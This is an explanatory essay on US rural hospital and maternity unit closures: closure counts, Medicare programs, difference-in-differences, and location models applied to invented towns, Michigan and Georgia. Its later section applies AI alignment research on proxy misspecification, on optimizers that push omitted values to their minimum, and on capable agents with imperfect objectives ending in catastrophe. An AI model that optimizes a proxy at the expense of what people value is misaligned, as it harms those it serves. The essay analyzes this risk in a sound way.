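# What rural health facility closures reveal about proxy objectives in public-sector optimization

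## Rural closures and proxy objectives: the background

Rural hospitals are small general hospitals that serve towns and farming districts, usually with an emergency room, a laboratory and a few inpatient beds. More than 800 have closed in the United States since 1970, according to *Assuring Essential Rural Hospital Care* (Pope, 2025), an issue brief for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

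The governments, insurers and owners who decide whether a hospital stays open rely mostly on figures that are easy to count, such as cost per case, bed occupancy, number of visits or average distance to the next hospital. The public wants survival, care within reach and a community that can function. These are the intended outcome, which is what the service exists to achieve. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that decision-makers optimize in place of the intended outcome. In maternity care, the intended outcome might be that women in labor reach a delivery room in time, and the proxy might be the cost of each delivery. The two often improve together, and a cheaper maternity unit may well be busier and safer. But a proxy can also improve while the intended outcome does not, and decades of rural closures provide a good deal of evidence about when this happens.

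A health facility closure can mean the end of inpatient care or of all care. In a conversion, a hospital gives up its inpatient beds but keeps other services, such as an emergency room or a clinic. The standard American list, *Rural Hospital Closures*, from the Sheps Center at the University of North Carolina, records whether each hospital closed completely or converted. Among its 2025 entries, a hospital in Trinity, Texas, closed its 21 beds and kept no services, while Glenn Medical Center in California gave up 25 beds and kept its outpatient clinics. A hospital that shrank from 70 beds to 2 would still count as open.

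A unit closure ends one service, usually maternity, while the hospital stays open, so it does not appear on lists of closed hospitals. *Reimagining and reinvesting in rural hospital markets* (Carroll, Planey and Kozhimannil, 2022) reports that the share of rural US counties with hospital maternity care fell from three-quarters in the 1980s to 55 percent in 2004 and 40 percent in 2018.

### How many hospitals have closed

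Calianos and colleagues published the most recent national count of hospital closures and openings in JAMA in October 2026. *Hospital closures outpace openings 2-to-1 Since 2010* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) explains that they used the American Hospital Association's annual survey to follow 4,962 non-federal acute care hospitals from 2010 to 2025. Over that period, 432 hospitals closed and 216 opened, with a net loss of more than 24,000 beds. Of the hospitals that closed, 117 kept some outpatient care.

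The closure rate was 9.1 percent for urban hospitals and 8.3 percent for rural ones. That gap was not statistically significant, so the rates appear to be about equal. Urban and rural areas differed more in openings, as most new hospitals were urban, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Urban, rural hospitals closing at similar rates, study finds* (2026), a reprint of a Stateline news report. In both settings, the hospitals that closed were more likely to serve socially vulnerable communities, as Feldscher notes in *Hospital closures on the rise in both rural and urban areas* (2026).

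Five months earlier, *Determinants of Rural Hospital Closures or Conversions in the United States* (Volkov, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a brief from the US Department of Health and Human Services, had put the rural rate since 2010 at 8 percent and the urban rate at 3.5 percent. The rural rate agrees with the JAMA count, but the urban rate is quite different. The JAMA urban rate seems more reliable because Calianos and colleagues drew both rates from a single survey. A footnote in the federal brief also mistakenly gives 195 rural closures since 2010, while the Sheps Center lists 153 since 2010 and 196 since 2005.

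Those 153 consist of 85 complete closures and 68 conversions. The count excludes hospitals that became "rural emergency hospitals", a category Congress recently created. The consultancy Chartis includes them and gets a total of 206, according to Fierce Healthcare's *With 417 rural hospitals at risk of closing*. This choice explains much of the difference between published totals.

Estimates of future closures vary more widely. The best-known one comes from the Center for Healthcare Quality and Payment Reform (CHQPR), an advocacy center that campaigns for higher insurer payments to small hospitals. The July 2026 edition of its *Rural Hospitals at Risk of Closing* lists 700 rural hospitals, a third of the national total, as at risk, and more than 260 of those as at immediate risk. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Nearly 700 rural hospitals are at risk of closure*, explains that "immediate" means a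 hospital's reserves could cover its losses for two or three years at most. Chartis counts 417 vulnerable hospitals.

Neither number is a forecast. According to the Sheps count, fewer than ten rural hospitals a year have closed or converted since 2010, and hospitals with weak finances often recover. Pope reports that of the rural hospitals that were unprofitable in 2008, half had returned to profit by 2018, 17 percent had merged and 7 percent had closed. However, the 2025 budget law could make that record a poor guide to the future.

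### Critical access hospitals, rural emergency hospitals and the 2025 law

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays most hospitals a set amount for each inpatient stay. It bases that amount on national average costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Payment for Rural or Geographically Isolated Hospitals, 2026*. A hospital with few patients spreads its costs over few stays and tends to lose money at these rates, so Congress has made exceptions.

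Medicare's largest special payment program for rural hospitals, the critical access hospital program, dates from 1997. A critical access hospital has no more than 25 acute care beds, keeps its average acute stay to 96 hours or less and runs an emergency service at all hours, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Critical Access Hospitals (CAHs)*. In return, Medicare pays it 101 percent of its reported costs, before some statutory deductions. Nearly 1,400 hospitals hold the status, and they received $12 billion in cost-based Medicare payments in 2023, according to *Critical Access Hospitals Payment System* (2025), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

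The law also required critical access hospitals to be more than 35 miles from the nearest other hospital by primary road, or 15 by secondary road. Until 2006, a state could waive this requirement by declaring a hospital a "necessary provider", and hospitals admitted that way kept their status. The waivers opened a program for isolated hospitals to almost any small rural hospital. Pope reports that 80 percent of critical access hospitals now lie within 35 miles of another source of emergency care.

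The rural emergency hospital designation took effect in 2023. Hospitals with 50 or fewer beds qualify if they give up acute inpatient care and keep a staffed emergency department open around the clock. In return, Medicare adds 5 percent to its usual outpatient rates and makes a flat monthly payment, which is $295,051.54 in 2026, or about $3.5 million a year. *Rural Emergency Hospitals* (2025), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, specifies that every such hospital gets the same monthly payment, whatever its size or revenue.

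The Sheps Center's *Rural Emergency Hospitals* lists 61 hospitals that have converted to rural emergency hospitals. Of these, 56 still operate as such, three switched to a different hospital type, and two closed. One of the two was Sturgis Hospital in Michigan. Tribble and Leys (2026) report in *Earlier Lifeline for Rural Hospitals Faces Test Under 'Big Beautiful' Law* that use of its emergency department fell after the conversion and that it closed in June 2026.

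The July 2025 budget law will cut federal spending on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, by an estimated $911 billion over ten years, including about $137 billion in rural areas, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025). The law also created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion in grants between 2026 and 2030. States may spend no more than 15 percent of an award on paying providers for care and may not use the money to keep a struggling hospital running from month to month.

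### Closure without a planner

Most US closures follow insolvency, and no optimizer chooses them. Alan Sager, a health policy professor at Boston University, says that nobody in state government, Medicare, Medicaid or private insurance is accountable for identifying where hospitals are needed. Volkov and colleagues compared 125 rural hospitals that closed or converted between 2012 and 2023 with 1,940 that stayed open. The closed or converted hospitals had an average profit margin of minus 2 percent, against plus 5 percent for the rest. Their debts equaled 64 percent of their assets, against 34 percent, and they filled 31 percent of their beds, against 47 percent. Choice does play some part, because 65 percent of the closed or converted hospitals belonged to a larger system, whose managers can decide which sites to give up.

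Even without a planner's formula, payment rules favor hospitals much as an objective of maximizing visits per facility would. Suppose two emergency rooms each cost $3 million a year to staff day and night (the figures are invented). The one in a large town sees 15,000 patients, so a visit costs $200. The one in a small town sees 3,000, so a visit costs $1,000. If insurers pay $400 a visit, the large town's emergency room ends the year $3 million ahead and the small town's ends it $1.8 million behind, although both were equally ready to treat patients. CHQPR objects that insurers pay nothing for keeping doctors and nurses on standby. If this continues across a country for thirty years, the surviving hospitals will be the ones with high patient volume.

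Selecting on patient volume makes some sense. Volkov and colleagues found that rural hospitals in counties bordering an urban county were 80 percent more likely to close than those farther out, other things equal. This is probably because residents near a city drive past the local hospital. Insolvency therefore falls more heavily on places with an alternative nearby, and a careful planner might well have made similar choices. But the process has no check for exceptions, such as an isolated hospital that fails because its insurers pay badly or its owner borrowed too much.

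Elsewhere, authorities use explicit criteria to plan closures, as they have for Dutch emergency departments, Swedish hospitals and the US veterans' health system. Planners may also use location models to choose which sites to keep open, given demand and distances. In these cases the proxy objective is written down, so people can dispute it.

### The case for closing

Some closures are good policy, partly because hospitals have high fixed costs. Pope estimates that these make up 84 percent of hospital spending, so a half-empty hospital costs nearly as much to run as a full one. Hospitals are most efficient at around 200 beds, and most rural hospitals have fewer than 25. The median rural hospital has 7 inpatients on a given day, compared with 102 in cities, and in isolated communities the median is 2. A maternity unit that can safely perform an emergency caesarean needs about 200 births a year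 to cover its costs.

For some procedures, quality of care is also a reason to close low-volume hospitals. Surgical teams that operate often tend to get better results, and Pope cites more complications and higher mortality after heart surgery at low-volume hospitals, and worse function after knee replacements. Patients seem to know this. In 2018, rural Medicare patients had 40 percent of their inpatient procedures somewhere other than the nearest hospital, and the nearest hospital could have performed 88 percent of those. If a weak hospital closes and its patients move to a stronger one, average care improves, and the money saved could pay for ambulances or clinics.

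Carroll and colleagues accept much of this but add reasons for caution. Quality scores are noisy when a hospital has few patients, since one death changes the rate a great deal. Researchers developed most of the common quality measures in urban hospitals, and these may miss what rural hospitals do best, which is stabilizing patients and transferring them. Critical access hospitals have higher mortality than urban hospitals for some conditions but fewer complications after surgery. Some residents cannot travel, so the patients who drive to the city are a poor guide to how the rest would manage.

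The argument for consolidation is strongest for care that patients can schedule and travel for, such as a knee replacement. It is weaker for time-sensitive conditions such as stroke, heart attack or sepsis, because delayed treatment raises the risk of death. Carroll and colleagues name emergency care as a service for which local access is essential. Even Pope, who is skeptical of subsidies for small inpatient wards, wants Medicare to pay isolated hospitals a lump sum for keeping an emergency room open. CHQPR also wants payment for standby capacity but objects to making hospitals give up their beds to get it, so the remaining dispute is over inpatient beds.

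### Utilization, unmet need and Goodhart's law

Nearly every figure so far is based on utilization, the recorded use of care. If an emergency room bills for 3,000 visits in a year, those visits are its utilization. Unmet need is care that people needed but did not receive. A man with chest pain who stays home because he decides the drive is too long has an unmet need that will not appear in any claims record.

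Low utilization can mean good health, care sought elsewhere, or care forgone. Rural Medicare patients use a third fewer services than urban ones, largely because they see fewer specialists, and Pope reports that rural and urban residents have similar overall rates of unmet need. Yet rural age-adjusted mortality is 26 percent higher than in large metropolitan areas. Visit counts alone cannot show how much of that gap in services is harmless. An allocation tool, meaning any model, formula or algorithm that recommends where facilities, money or staff should go, will miss these differences if it uses recorded visits as a measure of demand. When a clinic cuts its hours, visits fall, and the drop then looks like a reason to cut further.

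Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Critical access payment is a mild case. Before Medicare began basing payments on it, reported cost was a fair guide to what a small hospital needed to survive. Between 1998 and 2002, payments per discharge at these hospitals rose by 21 percent, and the daily cost of their post-acute care almost quadrupled. Part of that growth was intended, since the program existed to move money into poor hospitals. But one analysis that Pope cites found that 1,300 conversions to critical access status averted only about 25 closures in the first eight years, so most of the extra money went to hospitals that would have stayed open without it.

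### Difference-in-differences

To learn what a closure did, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Most of the studies that bear on this use difference-in-differences, which compares the before-and-after change in places with a closure with the change in similar places without one. Suppose that deaths per 10,000 residents a year run as follows (the numbers are again invented):

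| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties whose hospital closed | 110 | 118 | +8 |
| Similar counties that kept theirs | 100 | 105 | +5 |

The estimated effect of closure is 8 minus 5, or 3 extra deaths per 10,000. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of 8. The two groups do not need to start at the same level, because the method uses only the changes.

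This comparison assumes that, without the closure, deaths in both groups would have changed by the same amount. If the counties that lost a hospital were already heading for a rise of 7 because jobs and young people were leaving, the closure added 1 death, not 3. Researchers usually test the assumption by checking whether deaths in the two groups changed in parallel in the years before the closure.

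Volkov and colleagues found that occupancy at rural hospitals that later closed fell from about 40 percent eleven years before closure to 26.5 percent two years before, while hospitals that stayed open showed no such trend. The earliest figure comes from only ten hospitals, but the pattern held when the researchers included only hospitals with data for all five years before closure. Carroll and colleagues note that much of the recent economic work also found local decline before closures. A study that ignores this earlier decline will tend to attribute to the closure harm that was already under way.

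Studies can also underestimate the harm from a closure. If patients from the closed hospital crowd into the emergency room of a neighboring county that is in the comparison group, care gets worse in both groups and the difference between them shrinks. Similarly, if a hospital had lost its surgeon and half its patients before it closed, a study that measures change from the closure date will miss most of what the town lost.

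## What location models optimize and what they leave out

Difference-in-differences can measure the harm from a closure only after the facility has closed. A planner who has to decide beforehand often uses a location model, whose equations show exactly which outcomes the model includes and omits.

### Three standard models

In these models, $i$ indexes communities, $j$ indexes hospital sites, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance from community $i$ to site $j$. The weight $w_i$ is the demand in community $i$, which may be its population or its recorded visits. The variable $y_j$ equals 1 if site $j$ stays open and 0 if it closes, and $p$ is the number of sites the budget allows.

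The p-median model makes the total distance that people travel as small as possible:

$$\min \sum_i \sum_j w_i\, d_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad x_{ij} \le y_j \text{ for every } i, j, \qquad \sum_j y_j = p$$

Here $x_{ij}$ equals 1 if community $i$ uses site $j$ and 0 otherwise. The constraints assign each community to exactly one open site and keep $p$ sites open. Total demand is fixed, so minimizing total distance also minimizes average distance.

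The maximal covering model uses a coverage standard, a rule that counts people as served if they live within a set distance or time of a facility. Call that distance $S$, and let $z_i$ equal 1 if at least one open site lies within $S$ of community $i$. The model serves as many people as it can with $p$ sites:

$$\max \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \le \sum_{j:\, d_{ij} \le S} y_j \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_j y_j = p$$

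The set covering model has no limit on sites. It finds the fewest that cover everyone:

$$\min \sum_j y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j:\, d_{ij} \le S} y_j \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The weights $w_i$ no longer appear, so a hamlet of ten people imposes the same condition as a city. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, gives a more general form that minimizes the total cost of the sites.

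*Maximal Covering Location Problem* (2025) traces the p-median model to Hakimi and credits Church and ReVelle with introducing maximal covering for planners who could not afford to cover everyone. *Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries* (2026) lists studies that used the p-median model to assign health workers to areas and maximal covering to place cold storage for vaccines.

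### Three towns and one closure

In an invented region, a city has 60,000 people, town B has 9,000 and town A has 3,000, and each has a hospital. A is 30 miles from B and 45 from the city, and B is 20 miles from the city. One hospital must close. Neither town's hospital could absorb the city's patients, so the choice is between A and B.

If the hospital in A closes, A's 3,000 residents travel 30 miles to B, for a total of 90,000 person-miles. If B's closes, 9,000 people travel 20 miles to the city, for a total of 180,000. The p-median model therefore selects A's hospital for closure. This adds an average of 1.25 miles per person across the region, but the 3,000 residents of A have a 30-mile trip and nothing changes for the other 69,000 people.

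A 30-mile coverage standard does not distinguish between the two options, because everyone lives within 30 miles of a hospital either way. Set covering at the same standard absurdly keeps only B's hospital, which is within 30 miles of both A and the city, because nothing in the formula limits how many patients one site can treat. The maximal covering answer depends on the radius. At 25 miles, B closes, because closing A would leave 3,000 people uncovered and closing B would leave none. At 15 miles, A closes, because closing it would leave 3,000 uncovered and closing B would leave 9,000.

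Now suppose the planner wants to minimize deaths. There are 4 emergencies per 1,000 people a year, and a patient's risk of death rises by half a percentage point for each mile traveled beyond 20. Town A has 12 emergencies a year. If its hospital closes, each of those patients travels 10 miles past the threshold, which adds 5 percentage points of risk per patient, or 0.6 deaths a year in total. Town B has 36 emergencies a year, but its residents would travel exactly 20 miles, so closing its hospital adds no deaths and the planner chooses to close that one.

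| Objective | Close A | Close B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance (person-miles) | 90,000 | 180,000 | Close A |
| People within 30 miles | 72,000 | 72,000 | Tie |
| People within 25 miles | 69,000 | 72,000 | Close B |
| People within 15 miles | 69,000 | 63,000 | Close A |
| Extra deaths a year | 0.6 | 0 | Close B |
| Total distance, weighted by recorded visits | 45,000 | 180,000 | Close A |

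Minimizing total distance and minimizing deaths lead to different closures because of the 20-mile threshold. If risk rose by half a point per mile from the first mile, closing A would cause 1.8 deaths a year and closing B 3.6, and the p-median answer would be right. Adding up person-miles treats one extra mile for thirty people as equal to thirty extra miles for one person. That is reasonable for fuel and time, but misleading for heart attacks if short delays do little harm and long ones do a lot.

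The death count is also a proxy, because it is calculated as if all three hospitals treat emergencies equally well. If a patient's risk of dying were more than 5 percentage points higher at A's small hospital than at B's, closing A would save lives despite the longer drive. The death count also leaves out scheduled care, for which closing B would add more total travel than closing A.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the planner weights towns by recorded visits. Suppose residents of B visit a hospital once a year on average and residents of A half as often, perhaps because A's hospital has already cut its hours. A's weight falls from 3,000 to 1,500, which halves the model's penalty for closing its hospital. That penalty drops from half of B's to a quarter, although the health of A's residents has not improved.

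### Michigan: better coverage, longer distances

Real networks show a similar conflict. In 2004 a Michigan state committee that was revising the approval process for new hospitals asked geographers to compare the existing network with an ideal one. In *Evaluating Michigan's community hospital access*, Messina, Shortridge and colleagues (2006) mapped the state's 139 community hospitals to 129 ZIP codes. They measured demand by patient days recorded in 2002, an average of 14,817 occupied beds a day. They preferred the maximal covering model to the p-median model, which can leave some patients far from care. They ran the covering model with straight-line distance limits of 10 and 20 miles.

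With the existing hospitals, 12.7 percent of demand lay more than 10 miles from the nearest one. When the model could place the 129 sites anywhere, that share fell to 3.4 percent, but the average distance to the nearest hospital rose from 4.7 to 5.7 miles.

That conclusion depends on which places the average includes. Only places within the limit count, so the 4.7-mile average for the existing network leaves out the 12.7 percent of demand that is farthest away. When the model brings some of those places within the limit, they enter the average and can raise it even if nobody's trip gets longer.

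The average distance also appears to be taken over ZIP codes rather than patients. Widening the limit from 10 to 20 miles for the existing hospitals adds only 11.6 percent of statewide demand, yet it raises the average from 4.7 to 7.9 miles. If the average were taken over patients, the added patients would have to live more than 30 miles away on average, beyond the 20-mile limit. So a ZIP code with 18 patient days a year seems to count as much as one with 49,506.

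Some residents probably would have had longer trips in the ideal network, since the model put fewer hospitals around Detroit and more in rural areas. The network's busiest site would have needed 1,246 beds a day, compared with 782 at the busiest site in the existing layout, because the software could not limit capacity. The published averages cannot show how many people would have traveled farther, because they leave out patients beyond the travel limit.

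The choice of radius mattered at least as much as in the three-town example. Messina and colleagues also kept all the existing hospitals and looked for the best places to add one, two or three. With the 10-mile limit, all three additions were on the northern edge of metropolitan Detroit. With the 20-mile limit, all three were in remote areas, though one was chosen partly because the Michigan data left out the nearest hospital, just across the border in Wisconsin.

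The committee's official test for an under-served area used yet another rule, requiring a contiguous area with at least 50,000 residents more than 30 minutes from a hospital. The Upper Peninsula had the most land beyond 30 minutes but too few people to qualify. The two areas that passed were growing commuter districts near Detroit and Grand Rapids, and the state judged even those too small to justify a new hospital. A population minimum makes sense because a hospital needs patients, but it also makes the places with the longest drives the least likely to qualify.

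### Georgia: 56 hospitals or 8

In maternity care, two definitions of access conflict. March of Dimes, a charity for maternal and infant health, defines a maternity care desert as a county with no hospital or birth center offering obstetric care and no obstetric provider. Other researchers count women who live more than 50 miles from a hospital with critical care obstetrics, the highest level of maternity care. Meredith et al. (2024) asked what Georgia would have to build to provide access under each definition.

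Optimization models for Georgia used 2017 data on 1.9 million women aged 18 to 44. To eliminate maternity care deserts, the state would need 56 new obstetric hospitals, one for each desert county, in addition to its existing 83. To bring every woman within 50 miles of critical care, it would need to upgrade 8 existing hospitals. The first two upgrades would cut the number of women beyond 50 miles from about 151,000 to 57,000.

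The two numbers are not directly comparable, since an upgrade costs less than a new hospital and the measures concern different services. The small overlap between the two groups of women is more telling. Of the roughly 217,000 women who lacked access by at least one definition, only 38,000, or 18 percent, lacked it by both.

The desert measure is a poor target because it depends on county lines. Georgia has 159 counties, more than any other state except Texas, and many are small. Meredith et al. found that 82 percent of women in Georgia's deserts lived within 25 miles of an obstetric hospital, usually in a neighboring county. Nationally, 86 percent of the birthing population in deserts lives within 30 minutes of an obstetric hospital, according to *Navigating geographical disparities*. But people in deserts travel nearly four times as far on average as people in counties with full access.

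Building 56 hospitals could also do harm, because it would spread births across many low-volume units, which tend to have worse outcomes, and Georgia already has too few obstetric staff. Nobody has validated the 50-mile threshold for obstetrics, and the distance measure ignores whether a nearby hospital could handle an ordinary birth.

Georgia's maternity care deserts have spread since 2017, from 35 percent of counties in Meredith et al.'s data to nearly 44 percent in the March of Dimes report for 2026, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Nearly half of Georgia counties are maternity care deserts*. Nearly 158,000 women live in them. In the same March of Dimes report, about 159,000 women live more than 30 minutes from a hospital that delivers babies, according to 97.1 The River's *Nearly half of Georgia counties lack access to maternity care, report finds*. The two groups are nearly the same size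 but may not be the same women, so a planner who built for one group could miss much of the other.

### Recorded demand depends on access

The Georgia and Michigan models also differ in their weights. Meredith et al. used census data to weight each neighborhood by its number of women of reproductive age. Messina and colleagues used patient days, which depend on access as well as need.

Suppose the residents of community $i$ need $n_i$ visits a year and a share $a_i$ of those visits take place. Recorded visits are then

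$$v_i = n_i\, a_i$$

The share $a_i$ falls as distance, cost and waiting time rise. A planner who sets $w_i = v_i$ multiplies each community's need by its current access, so a needed visit counts for least where care is hardest to reach. In the example above, A's residents needed 3,000 visits and made 1,500. If the closure and the 30-mile drive cut that to 750, a later review that measured demand by visits would find that it had halved, and might conclude that closing the hospital was right.

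Messina and colleagues defined unmet demand as patient days for people who lived more than 10 or 20 miles from a hospital, so it included only patients who had been admitted. The demand figures for both the existing and the ideal network leave out people who never got to a hospital.

Prenatal care in rural Georgia has the same problem. Prabhu (2025), a reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, described a woman in the small town of Louisville who drove about 50 minutes each way to see her obstetrician. Other women cannot make such drives, which Prabhu gives as one reason Georgia's data on prenatal visits have worsened. If a model measured demand by those visits, its estimate for Louisville would fall as fewer women managed the trip, weakening the case for opening a clinic there.

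Visit counts can also overstate need. Roemer's law, named after the health researcher Milton Roemer, holds that new hospital beds tend to fill when the population is insured. Some recorded use in well-served cities therefore reflects the supply of beds, while visit counts in remote towns can understate need.

Population weights avoid both problems, but they treat an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old as equal demand. In Michigan, older people were concentrated in the north of the state, where hospitals were sparse, so weighting by population would have understated demand there. Patient days reflect age, but the data had gaps. The Michigan State University campus recorded only 18 patient days in a year, probably because students gave their parents' address.

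A better weight would estimate need from age, illness and death rates, which can all be measured without a visit to the local hospital. The estimate still has to avoid data that depend on access to care. Past spending, a common proxy for illness, depends heavily on access.

### Why omitted outcomes tend to fall

In the three-town example, minimizing total distance happened to increase deaths. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under some conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective always does harm eventually. They were writing about designers who give AI systems incomplete goals, but the mathematics applies to any optimizer.

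In this model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ defines which states are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so the attributes compete for the same limited resources. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$. The optimizer receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

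The first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

In an invented example, a health authority divides 100 units of money between scheduled care, $x$, and emergency cover, $y$. The public's utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so both matter and each has diminishing returns. At the start $x$ is 20, $y$ is 80, and utility is 13.4. The authority's target counts only scheduled care, so it improves whenever money moves from emergency cover to scheduled care. Utility rises at first and peaks at 14.1 when the split is even. It then falls back to 13.4 when $x$ reaches 80, and to 10 when emergency cover has no money left. Someone who checked the results only up to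 the even split would conclude that the target was working.

This ending is worse than the start, but an omitted attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. The second theorem gives the exact condition under which it must be. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ has to be closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When this holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or lower, however low $u$ is. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and if each always uses up at least some minimum of the shared resource.

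Several of these assumptions fail in hospital planning. The proof requires an unlimited supply of small swaps, but a planner usually chooses once from a short list. The option with the lowest total distance may also be the safest. For example, if A were 20 miles from B instead of 30, closing A would minimize travel and add no deaths.

The constraint also assumes that every attribute competes with every other. In hospitals, some attributes improve together, as when merging two small surgical units reduces both costs and deaths. Cutting quality in such a case would free no resources to improve the proxy.

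Minimum service requirements also limit the harm. A critical access hospital must run an emergency service at all hours, whatever its budget target. If a rule in the invented budget kept emergency cover at 40 or more, the authority would stop at a split of 60 and 40, with utility at 14.1, which is better than where it began. The size of a small town limits the harm too. With 12 emergencies a year, A cannot lose more than 12 people a year to delay, which would be terrible for A but far less than the theorem's unlimited loss. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), raises a similar doubt, listing as a concern whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

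The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting what closures do, but more useful for deciding where to look for harm. The outcomes most at risk are those that are funded from the same money as the counted ones, have no legal minimum and do not improve with patient volume, such as round-the-clock emergency cover in a small town outside the critical access program.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed remedies, including one that lets the optimizer change only the counted attributes and keeps the rest fixed. A location model can do a version of this with one more constraint. If the p-median planner in the example also required every town to be within 20 miles of a hospital, A could not close and B would close instead.

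Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most to them. This is guaranteed to work only if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A closure is one large step, and the staff soon find other jobs, so this remedy suits yearly budgets better than closures.

### When a proxy stops helping

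Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that omit something people value. Sven Neth objected in 2026 that a proxy can respond to everything people value and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, using proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates.

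They looked at the states in which no attribute can improve without making another worse. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for any such state, however little people like it, some proxy of this kind leads a strong optimizer there. In their example, a restaurant manager values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. At some exchange rates, the manager serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction completely.

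In the three-town example, closing B instead of A adds 90,000 person-miles and avoids 0.6 deaths. A planner who counts both travel and deaths will close B only if they weigh one death more heavily than 150,000 person-miles. Adding deaths to the objective therefore still requires someone to choose an exchange rate between deaths and travel. Cross and colleagues prove only that bad proxies exist, and they do not address how often a careful planner would pick one.

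A short list of options makes a safe proxy easier to find. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about proxies that never mislead, meaning that raising the proxy never lowers the true goal. When the options vary continuously, the only such proxies rank all options exactly as the true goal does or treat them all as equal. When the list is finite, a useful proxy that differs from the true goal and never misleads exists under mild conditions.

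In the three-town example, the longest trip from any town is a safe measure. It is 30 miles if A closes and 20 if B closes, so minimizing it means closing B, as minimizing deaths does. On another list, minimizing the longest trip could keep a hospital open for ten remote residents to the detriment of thousands elsewhere. A planner cannot know that a proxy is safe without independent evidence about which closures cause deaths.

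How hard the planner pushes the proxy also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote the measure $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

They then asked how well $M$ tracks $G$ among the options that score highest on $M$. The answer depends on how often the error is very large. If errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are rare, and the link between $M$ and $G$ weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest-scoring options are mostly those with the largest errors, and a higher score can correspond to a worse outcome.

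For errors of that second kind, they suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal across all options is $\rho$, it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the smallest share of options a planner can safely pick is about half. At 0.99 it is 14 percent, and picking the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Closures happen at the bottom of a ranking, but the same reasoning applies there if scores can be far too low. A planner who closes the one hospital in a hundred with the fewest visits is being extremely selective, and may be closing the one with the most misleading visit count. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that the error in the measure is unrelated to the goal. For recorded visits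 the two are probably related, because the count is too low where access is worst.

Visits are also only a means to health, and even slightly confusing the two can lead to bad results. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an optimizer can either reach its goal and then spend a long time in a state that earns nothing, or stay at a stepping stone that earns a small reward in every period. Staying earns a higher average reward, so the optimizer never goes on to the goal. A clinic paid per visit has a similar incentive, because a patient whose blood pressure comes under control needs fewer appointments.

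Proxies can still be useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes in a complex world. Under their conditions, a very capable agent ends in catastrophe, while one whose capabilities are limited by the right amount does better than no agent. Planners choosing closures have far fewer options than the agent in that study, so the catastrophe is a poor analogy, but the point about moderation still applies. A rough measure like total distance is sound for ruling out clearly bad options, such as closing the city's hospital. Using it to choose between A and B is much riskier, because their totals are close and they differ in the outcome it omits.

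El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system whose recommendations changed its users' preferences, and found that strong optimization could become harmful even in that simple setting. They warn that tests on a fixed set of past data cannot detect this, because the data were collected before the system had any effect. A location model could perfectly reproduce last year's visits in all three towns and still be wrong about A, because A's residents made those visits when they had a hospital.

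## Forecasts and planning models used before closures

Researchers and governments have applied models like these to real hospital networks and published their forecasts. Most estimated how closing a given facility would affect patients. Others tried to predict which hospitals would close, which requires different data.

### Four southeastern states

In *The impact of hospital closures on geographical access* (2017), Burkey, Bhadury, Eiselt and Toyoglu looked for the least harmful way to close up to 10 percent of the hospitals in each of four southeastern US states. They judged the remaining hospitals on efficiency, coverage and equality. In location studies, efficiency usually means total or average travel distance, and equality means how similar people's travel distances are. None of the three measures got much worse when only a few optimally chosen hospitals closed in a state.

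An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *A location-based comparison of health care services in four U.S. states* (Burkey, Bhadury and Eiselt, 2012), helps to explain why. It compared existing hospitals with two ideal layouts, one that minimized distance and one that reached as many patients as possible within a set limit. The existing locations gave near-optimal access. If few hospitals were badly placed, closing some of them has little effect on average access probably because neighboring hospitals serve overlapping areas. A statewide average also dilutes a large loss in one town, as the 1.25-mile average did in the three-town example.

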